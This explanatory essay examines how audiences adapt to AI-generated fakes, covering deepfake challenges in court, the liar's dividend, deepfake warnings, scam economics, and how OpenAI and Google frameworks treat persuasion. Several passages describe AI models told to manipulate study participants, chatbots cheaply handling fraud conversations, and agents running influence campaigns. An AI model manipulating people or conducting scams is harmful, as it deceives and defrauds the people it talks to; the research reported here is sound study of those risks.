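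Some accusations of fakery are too vague for anyone to check. In October 2026, four days after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron said that AI-generated images of events that never happened were circulating. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that he didn't identify the images. The Australian fact-checkers Lee and Summers confirmed in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that fake footage was circulating, so Macron may have been right. But a viewer with an authentic clip of a burning car couldn't tell from his statement whether he meant that clip.

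### What a failed challenge costs in court

A judge can make people explain their claims that evidence is fake. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that a recording of Elon Musk speaking at a 2016 conference might be a deepfake, because famous people are often targets. The recording had been on YouTube for years. Βλαχάκης reports that the judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

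The challenge failed, but a challenge can be worth making even when it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Dashti uses the term *synthetic doubt* for an objection that digital evidence may be AI-made. Such an objection can delay a trial, force the parties into expensive disputes between experts, reduce the weight judges give to a video, and give people outside the courtroom a talking point.

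Properly answering a claim that an authentic recording is fake may take the original file, the phone that recorded it, records from the platform that hosted it, laboratory analysis and an expert witness. Prosecutors can often afford this, but defence teams, victims' lawyers and local journalists often can't. If a case relies on 200 clips and a full check of each takes an expert three days, a lawyer can challenge them all in one sentence, and answering would take 600 days of expert work.

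Dashti proposes three steps to prevent this. First, whoever offers a clip explains where it came from and how it was collected and stored. Second, whoever objects must give a specific reason, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata (the data a device stores about when and where it made a file) or several versions that don't match. Saying that AI can fake videos is not enough. Third, if the objector gives such a reason, the judges order a closer check, in proportion to how much depends on the clip. If ten of the 200 objections came with a specific reason, the checks would take 30 days.

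The court's founding treaty forbids it to make defendants prove anything. Dashti argues that the court could still require them to give a reason for doubting a clip, because giving a reason isn't the same as proving the clip is fake. He adds that the court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without having to prove their innocence. He would set a lower standard for people who can't see the original file because the other side holds it.

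The proposal would do more to stop vague objections than specific ones. Messaging apps often strip metadata, and witnesses in war zones lose phones, so a lawyer could find a specific reason to doubt many authentic clips. Dashti lists a missing original as an acceptable reason. In those cases, the saving would depend on judges ordering only small checks for clips that other evidence supports. This is untested in practice, because no chamber of the court has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

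### Honest people who lose a signal

Doubt can hurt people even when nobody accuses them of anything. A carefully written job application used to show that the applicant had made an effort, but AI can now write one in seconds. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to that signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to that job.

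Before AI writing tools became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because workers who wrote them had usually spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job successfully.

After AI tools spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and tailored proposals no longer predicted who would complete the job. The site introduced its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

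Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market using data from before AI and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once they could compete only on price. Other information on the site, such as a worker's reputation, didn't make up for the loss, because it explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

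These hiring figures come from a simulation that assumes proposals became completely useless. Real employers could recover some of the lost information with a short test or an interview. The fall in what employers paid for tailoring, however, was observed.

The employers recalibrated correctly when they stopped rewarding a type of text that was no longer informative. This still hurt able workers who wrote their own proposals, because employers couldn't tell their proposals from the rest. In the simulation, employers lost almost nothing because lower wages made up for worse workers, so they had little reason to pay for a better way of recognising good applicants.

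### Whether liars could always do this

People were dismissing real evidence as fake long before AI could fabricate it. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed a report by Amnesty International by saying "You can forge anything these days". If such denials already worked without AI, it has added little to their effect.

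Schiff and colleagues' third experiment gives this reply some support. They compared three responses to a written scandal: an apology, a plain denial, and a claim that the story was misinformation. The misinformation claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore work no better than a plain denial. Alternatively, plain denials may also have become more effective, because people now suspect fakery without being told to. We can't tell which explanation is right from this experiment, because it wasn't also run 20 years earlier.

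The reply is strong for scandals that people only read about, since a written report has always been open to denial. It is weaker for recordings. A denial of a recording is plausible only if some recordings are fake, and video used to be very hard to fake. Imagine 100 scandal videos. Everyone who appears in a fake says so, and some of the people in the authentic videos lie and say the same. A viewer who knows nothing else can then work out how often such a denial is true:

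| People in authentic videos who falsely say "AI" | Denials that are true if 1 of the 100 videos is fake | Denials that are true if 20 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| All | 1% | 20% |

AI makes false denials more believable by raising the number of fakes. Suppose 20 of 100 videos are fake, everyone shown in a fake denies it is real, and 5% of the people shown in the 80 authentic videos falsely do the same. Then 20 of the 24 denials, or 83%, are true. If only one of the 100 videos is fake, about five people lie, and about one denial in six is true.

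The table also shows that the dividend shrinks as more liars dismiss authentic videos as AI-generated. If everyone shown in an authentic video makes that claim, viewers learn nothing from the denial and liars gain nothing from it. Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether repeated claims reach that point. Viewers would first have to learn how often such claims are false, which is hard if most disputes end without a clear answer.

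When people often falsely claim that authentic videos of them are deepfakes, viewers have less reason to believe those who make the claim truthfully. Suppose viewers think a video has a 20% chance of being a deepfake before the person in it comments. If only 5% of people in authentic videos falsely call them deepfakes, the person's claim that the video is fake raises that chance to 83%. If everyone in authentic videos does so, the claim leaves the chance at 20%.

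## Why a warier audience can still be harmed

A deepfake can harm the person it shows even if viewers believe that person's denial, because people may think worse of someone after watching a scene they know never happened. Fraud can also continue when most people are sceptical, since a fraudster needs only a few people to pay. And when people learn to doubt one kind of message, fraudsters and forgers can imitate a kind that people still believe.

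### Influence without belief

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, report three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had made this deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some viewers first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

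A fake confession is not evidence of guilt, so people who accepted the warning should have answered like the control group. In the second experiment, the control group averaged −0.29, compared with 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for those who saw it with one. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on what the official said in it when they judged him guilty.

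The third experiment used British participants and a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 88% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who had read the warning.

Some of this influence may be reasonable, because the people who "agreed" that the video was a deepfake seem to include those who answered only "maybe". Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a confession is fake, and would put the chance of guilt at 40% without it. Allowing for the 30% chance that the confession is authentic, the viewer should put the chance of guilt at about 58%.

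The official was also fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. Some may have judged him as a character in a story, where a man who confesses on camera is usually guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments, in which a deepfake witness accused somebody else. A warning made people find the video less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on their judgement of guilt. Giving them reasons to distrust the witness as well didn't make the warning work better.

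Deepfakes can harm real politicians in a similar way. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Some of the Americans watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Some of the Dutch watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Others watched authentic speeches.

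In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that viewers found the videos far less believable than authentic speeches, but thought less of both politicians after watching the deepfakes. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, partly because opponents already rated them low. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the deepfakes but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Seeing the video twice hurt Pelosi, one of the two politicians, more than seeing it once, but didn't make it more believable.

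The average rating can fall because a minority of viewers were fooled. If one viewer in ten believed the video and lowered their rating by three points, the average would drop by 0.3 even if nobody else changed their mind. But fact-checks should then have restored some of the lost support by correcting those viewers, and they didn't, which counts against this explanation.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which is more reassuring about a single clip that appears a year before an election than about one that appears two days before it.

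A political deepfake may do little more harm than the same smear in text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* compared homemade political deepfakes with synthetic audio and text among 443 people. The 2025 study found that the deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20%, but they didn't consistently work better than plain text. Cartoonists have also long made politicians look ridiculous without fooling anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most items in a database of political deepfakes weren't intended to mislead, and that some were absurd satire.

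Sexual deepfakes can cause severe harm even if nobody believes them. Suppose a man makes a nude picture of a colleague with an AI tool and posts it in a group chat, where everyone knows it is fake. She still has to work with people who have seen it, and she can't know who saved a copy or where it will appear next. An accurate "AI-generated" label would hardly help her.

A false news video does less harm when fewer people believe it, but much of the harm from sexual deepfakes depends on how many people make, share and see the pictures. Wariness still helps a little, because an employer who comes across such a picture is less likely to think it is authentic. Someone whose authentic private pictures leak can also plausibly say that AI made them, a use of the liar's dividend that few people would object to.

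### Why fraud can pay when almost nobody falls for it

Emails that promise a share of a stolen fortune often mention Nigeria, a country many people associate with this fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurdity helps the fraudster. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes work. A believable email would attract many people who become suspicious halfway through and never pay, whereas a ridiculous one puts them off at the start, so the people who reply are mainly the most trusting.

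Herley also gives a rule for when it pays to approach everyone. Let d be the share of people who would end up paying, G the fraudster's profit from each of them, and C the cost of approaching one person. Approaching everyone is profitable when:

d > C/(G + C)

If a contact costs $0.05 and a victim loses $5,000, the right-hand side is 0.05/5,000, or one in 100,000. Suppose that one person in 1,000 used to fall for a particular fraud, and that public warnings cut this to one in 10,000:

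| | Messages sent | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100,000 | 100 | $495,000 |
| After, with the same number of messages | 100,000 | 10 | $45,000 |
| After, with ten times as many messages | 1,000,000 | 100 | $450,000 |

The warnings protect nine out of ten would-be victims if the fraudster doesn't respond to them. But the fraudster can send ten times as many messages, find as many victims as before and lose less than a tenth of the profit. Everyone else then gets ten times as much junk. The fraudster can do this only while there are new people to contact, because someone who has deleted one such message will probably delete the next.

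Warnings do more good when each target takes real effort to attack. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs. When one person in ten is a possible victim, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of possible victims. When only one in 100 is, it reaches 34%, because doubtful prospects are no longer worth pursuing. The number of victims therefore falls 24-fold, while the number of vulnerable people falls only tenfold.

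A wary person who deletes a fraudster's message at once wastes almost none of the fraudster's time, while one who catches on after a week of emails wastes a week of work. A public that spots frauds early therefore saves fraudsters some of the work of finding the people they can deceive.

AI changes the calculation by making conversation cheap. Suppose a believable message brings replies from 100 people who will pay $5,000 each and 30,000 who won't, while a far-fetched one brings replies from 60 who will pay and 1,000 who won't:

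| Opening message | Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | Profit if each reply costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | −$102,000 | $494,000 |
| Far-fetched | $279,000 | $300,000 |

Herley argued that when a person has to answer every reply, the far-fetched message earns the fraudster more. When a chatbot can answer for a few cents, the believable message earns more and also catches 40 people who would have seen through the far-fetched one. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change follows from Herley's model. Cheap AI conversation gives fraudsters less reason to target only the most trusting people, so being slightly more careful than average may protect people less than it used to.

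### What the fraud figures show

Surveys suggest that many people fall for fraud, not just the unusually gullible. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults and found that scammers had tricked 6% of them out of money in 2025, and 24% at some point in adulthood. The rate was similar across age groups, although older people are worse at spotting AI portraits. People without a degree were somewhat more likely to be victims, at 7% compared with 4% of graduates (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*).

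Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) gives a much higher figure, with 33% of adults reporting a scam in the previous year. The gap probably comes from Gallup's narrower definition, which counted only people tricked out of money and left out most card fraud and identity theft.

Americans are already suspicious. *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a poll in which 58% said they received messages, calls or advertisements every day that they suspected were scams. Gallup's figure was 41%. If that 41% received just one attempt a day each, the average adult would receive about 150 a year. With 6% of adults losing money, about one attempt in 2,500 would succeed. Many people receive several a day, so the real rate is lower, but even with ten times as many attempts it would be about one in 25,000, which is four times the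 break-even rate in the example.

The example's loss of $5,000 is also realistic, since the average loss in Gallup's survey was $5,578. But half of victims lost $500 or less, so a few very large losses make up most of the total. The five-cent cost per contact is only an assumption, and calls made by people cost far more.

Official figures for AI fraud are new. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3, separated it out for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the amounts for two large types of fraud:

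| | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |

(In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.)

Calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, probably the fraud people most associate with AI, accounted for only a little over $5 million in losses, according to PPC Land. Most of the losses came from investment fraud, which often takes weeks or months.

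The AI share could be too low because victims often can't tell that AI was involved. In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams included AI or a deepfake as far as the victims knew, compared with about 2% of complaints to the FBI. Some victims may also blame AI for something a person did. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate of $6.3 billion for AI fraud, from the Consumer Federation of America. This isn't evidence of a larger AI share, because the federation multiplied both the FBI's total and the AI part by about seven.

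Reported losses of all kinds rose by 26% in a year, although suspicion was already widespread. This fits Herley's argument but doesn't prove it, because victims may also have become more willing to report losses, and nobody knows how much people would have lost if the public had been less wary.

Being deceived can also make people too cautious. A woman Gallup interviewed had lost money to a fake jewellery advertisement. She later found the necklace she wanted for her daughter on Etsy but was afraid to buy it, so a seller who had nothing to do with the fraud lost a sale.

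### Checks that don't depend on suspicion

Another of Gallup's interviewees was an accountant whose firm confirms payment details by phone before sending money. She knew about payment fraud and still lost money to a fake advertisement on social media. Her firm's rule applied to every payment, so she didn't have to suspect anything at work, but at home she would have had to notice that something was wrong.

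Frauds often succeed because the request comes at a time when it seems normal. One victim was running the payroll when he received an email in which an employee appeared to ask for that day's wages to go to a different account. He was busy and made the change immediately. A phone call to the employee would probably have prevented the loss.

A firm can work out whether to call back about every request to change bank details. Suppose one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the average loss is $50,000 and a call costs $10 of staff time. Calling about all 1,000 requests costs $10,000 and saves $50,000, if the calls always catch the fraud. Calling only about suspicious requests costs less, but it misses fraudulent requests that seem genuine.

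A check has to go through a channel that the fraudster doesn't control, and it has to happen before any money is sent. One woman sent $60 to a friend who had asked for it on social media, as he sometimes did when money was short, but a fraudster had taken over his account. Writing back to ask "is that really you?" would have reached the fraudster. Another woman, whose cats were missing, got a call that seemed to come from the sheriff's department and then from a vet, and paid about $780 for surgery. Her husband phoned the city police, who told him it was a scam, but she had already paid.

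Families can also agree on a code word to ask for when a relative calls in distress. A fraudster can clone the relative's voice without knowing the word. There seems to be little published evidence on how many families use code words, or on whether people remember to ask when they hear a frightened child. Phoning the relative back on their usual number takes less preparation, but it can fail if they don't answer, and the fraudster may have an explanation ready for why they didn't.

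Banks and police can stop some frauds even when the victim suspects nothing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes 3,900 cases in which FBI staff asked banks to freeze diverted money. Fraudsters had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of it. But these were cases that the bureau took up, usually after somebody had quickly reported the transfer, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of all reported losses.

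In March 2025, the FBI got a fraudulent account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to it. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank recognised the account and asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. They were fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

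The FBI also contacts people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. It reached 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. That percentage doesn't apply to all victims, since people who have already realised are less likely to need such a call. Still, thousands of people were being defrauded without realising it, in a country where most adults see suspected scams every day. The bureau estimates that these calls saved victims $226 million.

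### Imitating whatever people still trust

Sceptical people still have to trust somebody, such as relatives, a bank, the police or a good newspaper. The names, faces and voices of those they trust become more valuable to imitate. In Gallup's survey, 19% of scams involved somebody posing as technical support, 15% as a bank employee and 14% as a person in government, politics or law enforcement. Government Technology reports that police in North Texas have warned about a rise in such impersonation, including calls that mimic relatives in distress.

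Scammers even impersonate the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which warns about them on its home page and says it never contacts people directly for information or money. Some of these scammers look for people who have already lost money in cryptocurrency fraud and offer to recover it. According to ASIS International, IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion.

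Victims of investment fraud have often learned not to trust strangers who offer investments. They now want help from an authority, and the fraudster pretends to be one. Herley noted in 2012 that people who had fallen for one fraud might be more likely to fall for a fake recovery service, so past victims are also promising targets under his model.

News brands have the same weakness. Since 2022, a Russian campaign that researchers call Doppelganger has published false articles on copies of the websites of *Der Spiegel*, *The Guardian* and other newspapers. Someone who no longer trusts anonymous posts and believes only established papers may readily believe such an article. A good newspaper can keep fakes out of its own pages, but it can't stop others from copying its design. Readers who open the paper's app or type in its address avoid the copies, while those who follow a link from social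 media may not.

Judging items by their source helps less when forgers imitate trusted sources. In the earlier example, a person who believed everything from a news agency and used a separate cut-off for anonymous accounts was wrong about 14% of the time. If forgers copy the agency's logo until 5% of the pictures that seem to come from it are fake, this person will believe all of those fakes and be wrong about 17% of the time. Using a single cut-off for every picture would now give an error rate of 20%, so paying attention to sources still helps.

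Forgers can also use authentic footage. A 2020 clip of a warehouse fire, captioned as if it came from this week's war, has no signs of AI generation such as extra fingers or strange shadows. A viewer who has learned to ask "is this AI?" will correctly answer no, and may then believe the caption. The lack of an AI label may reassure them further, as it seems to have done in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. A search for earlier copies would show that the clip is older than the war, but the viewer has to think to ask when and where it was filmed.

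*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that forgers still make most visual disinformation without sophisticated tools. That was also true before AI video became easy to make, so it isn't evidence that forgers are returning to old footage because audiences have become wary of AI. The fraud figures likewise record a lot of impersonation but don't show why fraudsters chose it. Fraudsters plausibly switch to imitating whichever sources people come to trust, because a name that nobody trusts is hardly worth copying, but testing this would take several years of data on which sources people trust and which ones fraudsters imitate.

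## How misuse forecasts change when the audience adapts

Fraudsters copy the names people still trust, and people then learn to doubt those names too. A forecast of misuse has to allow for both reactions. Most published threat models cover in detail who might make fakes and how cheaply, but give much less detail on how audiences will respond.

### What published threat models assume about the audience

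*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) examined how AI text might help people run covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The analysis grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers expected more propagandists, larger and cheaper campaigns, and messages harder to trace because each is worded differently.

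Goldstein and colleagues divide an influence campaign that uses language models into four steps: somebody builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and the people believe it. The audience comes in only at the last step, as a "susceptible target audience". Media literacy campaigns and AI tools for consumers might make it less susceptible, and the study concludes that countermeasures must address demand as well as supply. In this account the audience can change, but mainly because an institution steps in. The study also lists five unknowns that will affect how far propagandists adopt language models, including what new abilities emerge and when easy tools become public. None of the five is about how people will react once they know that anyone can generate text, an understandable omission in January 2023, when there was hardly any reaction to observe.

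The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, gives three reasons why manipulation may be harder in daily life than in a laboratory. Getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, people have more to lose from being wrong about things that matter to them, and they also hear competing views. These reasons would have applied in 2015 too, so they don't show whether audiences become harder to persuade as fakes spread. The review cites evidence that people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as easily deceived as others. It also lists a loss of trust in information systems as a possible harm, but doesn't estimate how trust or how easily people are deceived will change.

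AI companies' safety frameworks differ a good deal in how they treat persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria and often need solutions at the level of society. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal. Fortune (2025) quoted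 Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI didn't explain in detail which criteria persuasion fails, but the last one, whether the harm can be remedied, depends on how audiences respond. If people adjust what they trust within a few months of meeting a new kind of fake, the harm has a remedy and there is a case for leaving persuasion out. But nobody knows a quick remedy if people start distrusting everything instead.

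Thirteen months later, OpenAI returned to persuasion in a second framework, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can show who is trying to run a campaign, but it shows much less about F, the share of fakes that people accept, because the people who might believe a campaign are mostly on other companies' platforms.

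Some of this may soon be out of date, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The reasons concerned its models' hacking abilities, so the rewrite may not change anything about persuasion.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) seems to rely on the public to adapt. It sets an exploratory threshold for a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm. Google recommends protecting such a model's files against theft, but argues against the most expensive security because it expects the harm to come more slowly than in other areas and considers "social defenses" against large-scale misuse viable. The framework doesn't specify those defences, but they presumably include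 a public that learns to be careful, and there is little evidence that the public learns this well.

The threshold also depends on the audience, because Google defines it by a model's effect on people. Suppose a model talks 12% of people into a bad investment in 2026 but only 5% in 2028, because people have become wary of financial advice from chatbots. The same model might cross the threshold in 2026 and fall below it in 2028.

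*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies of how people respond to AI models, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In some conditions, researchers told the models to manipulate people who were making simulated investments or choosing dietary supplements. Success on one topic didn't predict success on another, and the models did worst on health. So a forecaster can't measure F for one kind of misuse and apply it to another. Each study measured responses at only one time, but Google has published the materials, and repeating the studies every year with the same model would show directly whether people adapt.

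| Threat model | Where the audience comes in | Can its response change? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023 | Last of four steps | Yes, through literacy campaigns and tools |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Limits on real-world persuasion | Partly, with no estimate over time |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion left out | Not considered |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Targets of campaigns | Not considered |
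| Google, 2026 | Effect on people defines the threshold | Assumed, as "social defenses" |

Severity thresholds also leave out the harms that an adapting audience could do most to reduce. OpenAI's newer framework concentrates on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025 averaged about $40,000. Together, such losses can exceed $1 billion a year without any one of them counting as severe.

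### The sceptics' case

Forecasts that ignore the audience tend to assume that more fakes will deceive more people. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disputed this in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an essay in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They addressed common fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal.

On quantity, they reply that misinformation was never scarce. Most people see little of it, and a small, very active minority sees most of it, largely because they want it. A man who distrusts the mainstream media and reads 20 false political stories a week would still have time for about 20 if AI added 20,000 more. People with no interest in such stories would keep ignoring them.

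Some researchers point out that producers of misinformation could already make polished fakes with tools like Photoshop and often didn't bother, because a crude picture with a false caption works well enough on people who want to believe it. They also argue that the evidence for large effects of tailored political messages is weak, and that a tailored message still has to reach its target.

The argument works well for political misinformation, which people partly choose, but less well where the sender chooses the audience. Nobody wants a call in which their daughter's cloned voice begs for money, but a fraudster needs only a phone number to place one. The quality of the fake also matters more in such calls, because the listener knows the voice and doesn't want to believe the story.

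The argument also assumes that AI lowers the cost of making content much more than the cost of spreading it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026, *Industrialized Deception*) think this is changing. Autonomous agents can write for each audience, post the results and adjust to what gets a reaction, so that computing power limits a campaign more than human labour does. They describe this as a move from abundant content to abundant coordination. If they are right, AI also helps to spread content, which Simon and colleagues thought was the hard part. But they offer more evidence of what such agents could do than of how many people the agents have misled.

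### What two election years showed

The 2024 elections went roughly as the sceptics predicted. In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation about elections, politics and social topics on its apps during the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of the cases and thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

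The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure, with AI accounting for only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. It adds that AI companies investigating influence operations that used their models found little sign that people widely shared the content. The companies were reporting on their own products, and they can only count the operations they catch.

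The share had probably risen by late 2026. Full Fact estimates that AI generates nearly a quarter of the false content it checks, far above the earlier 1%. The two figures come from different pools of content, so the real rise may be much smaller, but no rise at all would be surprising given how much better and cheaper video generators became in between.

Simon and colleagues made a claim about how much misinformation people consume in total, so a larger AI share doesn't refute it. Fakers could have replaced old war footage with generated war footage. A test of the claim would have to follow the same people's feeds for several years and count false items of every kind. Nobody seems to have published such a study for the period since 2024.

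The 2026 US midterms are a harder case for the sceptics, because campaigns paid to get AI-generated ads seen. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026), citing Poynter, puts the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies only about $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads. According to an October 2026 Fortune article, some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 partly AI-made videos, more than 70% of which didn't disclose the use of AI.

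Advertisers can show fakes to people who weren't looking for them, so a lack of demand gives much weaker protection here. But the campaigns would have bought advertising anyway, and much of the $187 million probably paid for the same airtime with different pictures. The figure is a rough guide to how often people saw AI-made ads, but it doesn't measure how many believed something false because of them, and no study seems to have measured that yet. Forecasters can still learn from it that exposure may rise enormously in two years when somebody is willing to pay.

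### What harm ratings add

When researchers lack data on whether people believed a fake, they can rate the harm it might cause. Full Fact and the University of Westminster did this in *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which rated 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. People across Britain saw these items tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantively false or misleading picture, and that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, while the other 66 had very little or none.

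Even in a collection of AI misinformation, most items seemed unlikely to do much, which supports the sceptics. But 46 of the 112 items (41%) seemed capable of harm, and the possible harms included vigilante violence, damage to people's health and losses from scams.

The researchers also rated how many people each possible harm could affect. In 39 cases the harm could affect a large part or all of society, in ten a particular group such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or police officers, and in nine only individuals. The counts add up to more than 46 because one item can have several outcomes. Most of the rated potential for harm therefore lies in social unrest and slow changes in attitudes, where it is hard to show afterwards that a fake made a difference. Scams affect fewer people, but their effect is easier to show because they leave bank records.

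These ratings estimate what could happen rather than what did. They also depend on how readily people believe the items, so an item that deserved its rating in 2025 might have less effect in 2028. Full Fact also considers that the 94 misleading items give people more reason to distrust information, and counts this as an effect on society. A forecaster who counts only the people who believe the items would see the same distrust as an improvement.

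### A simple model of exposure and belief

A very small model shows how much adaptation could matter. Let N be the number of times people meet a fake, and F the share of fakes they accept:

number of deceptions = N × F

F was 0.42 in the picture test by Li and colleagues and 0.15 for the warier viewer in the earlier example. If wariness cuts F by that much while exposures rise tenfold, deceptions rise by a factor of 10 × 0.15/0.42, or a little over 3.5. A forecaster who assumes a naive audience would predict a tenfold rise, which is nearly three times too high. One who expects wariness to solve the problem would predict too few deceptions. The two effects cancel only if exposures rise by a factor of 2.8.

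The same wariness makes people reject authentic items. In that example H, the share of authentic items accepted, fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Suppose a person has time for 1,000 items a month, of which ten are fakes at first and 100 later:

| | Fakes accepted | Authentic items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fakes, original audience | 4 | 198 |
| 100 fakes, original audience | 42 | 180 |
| 100 fakes, audience wary of everything | 15 | 450 |
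| 100 fakes, audience wary only of unfamiliar sources | 15 | 315 |

Wariness of everything prevents 27 deceptions but causes 270 extra rejections of authentic items. This is worthwhile only if believing a fake is more than ten times as bad as rejecting something authentic. The last row assumes that half of the authentic items come from familiar sources and that all the fakes come from unfamiliar ones. People who keep their old trust in the familiar sources avoid as many fakes with half as many extra rejections. A forecast of harm therefore depends heavily on whether people recalibrate their trust or just become more suspicious of everything.

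N, the number of fakes people encounter, is limited by the time they have. The fake share of a feed can rise tenfold from 1%, but at most fivefold from 20%. The sceptics would add that exposure grows much more slowly than production. If fakers make ten times as many fakes but people encounter only twice as many, the warier audience is deceived 29% less often than the original audience was.

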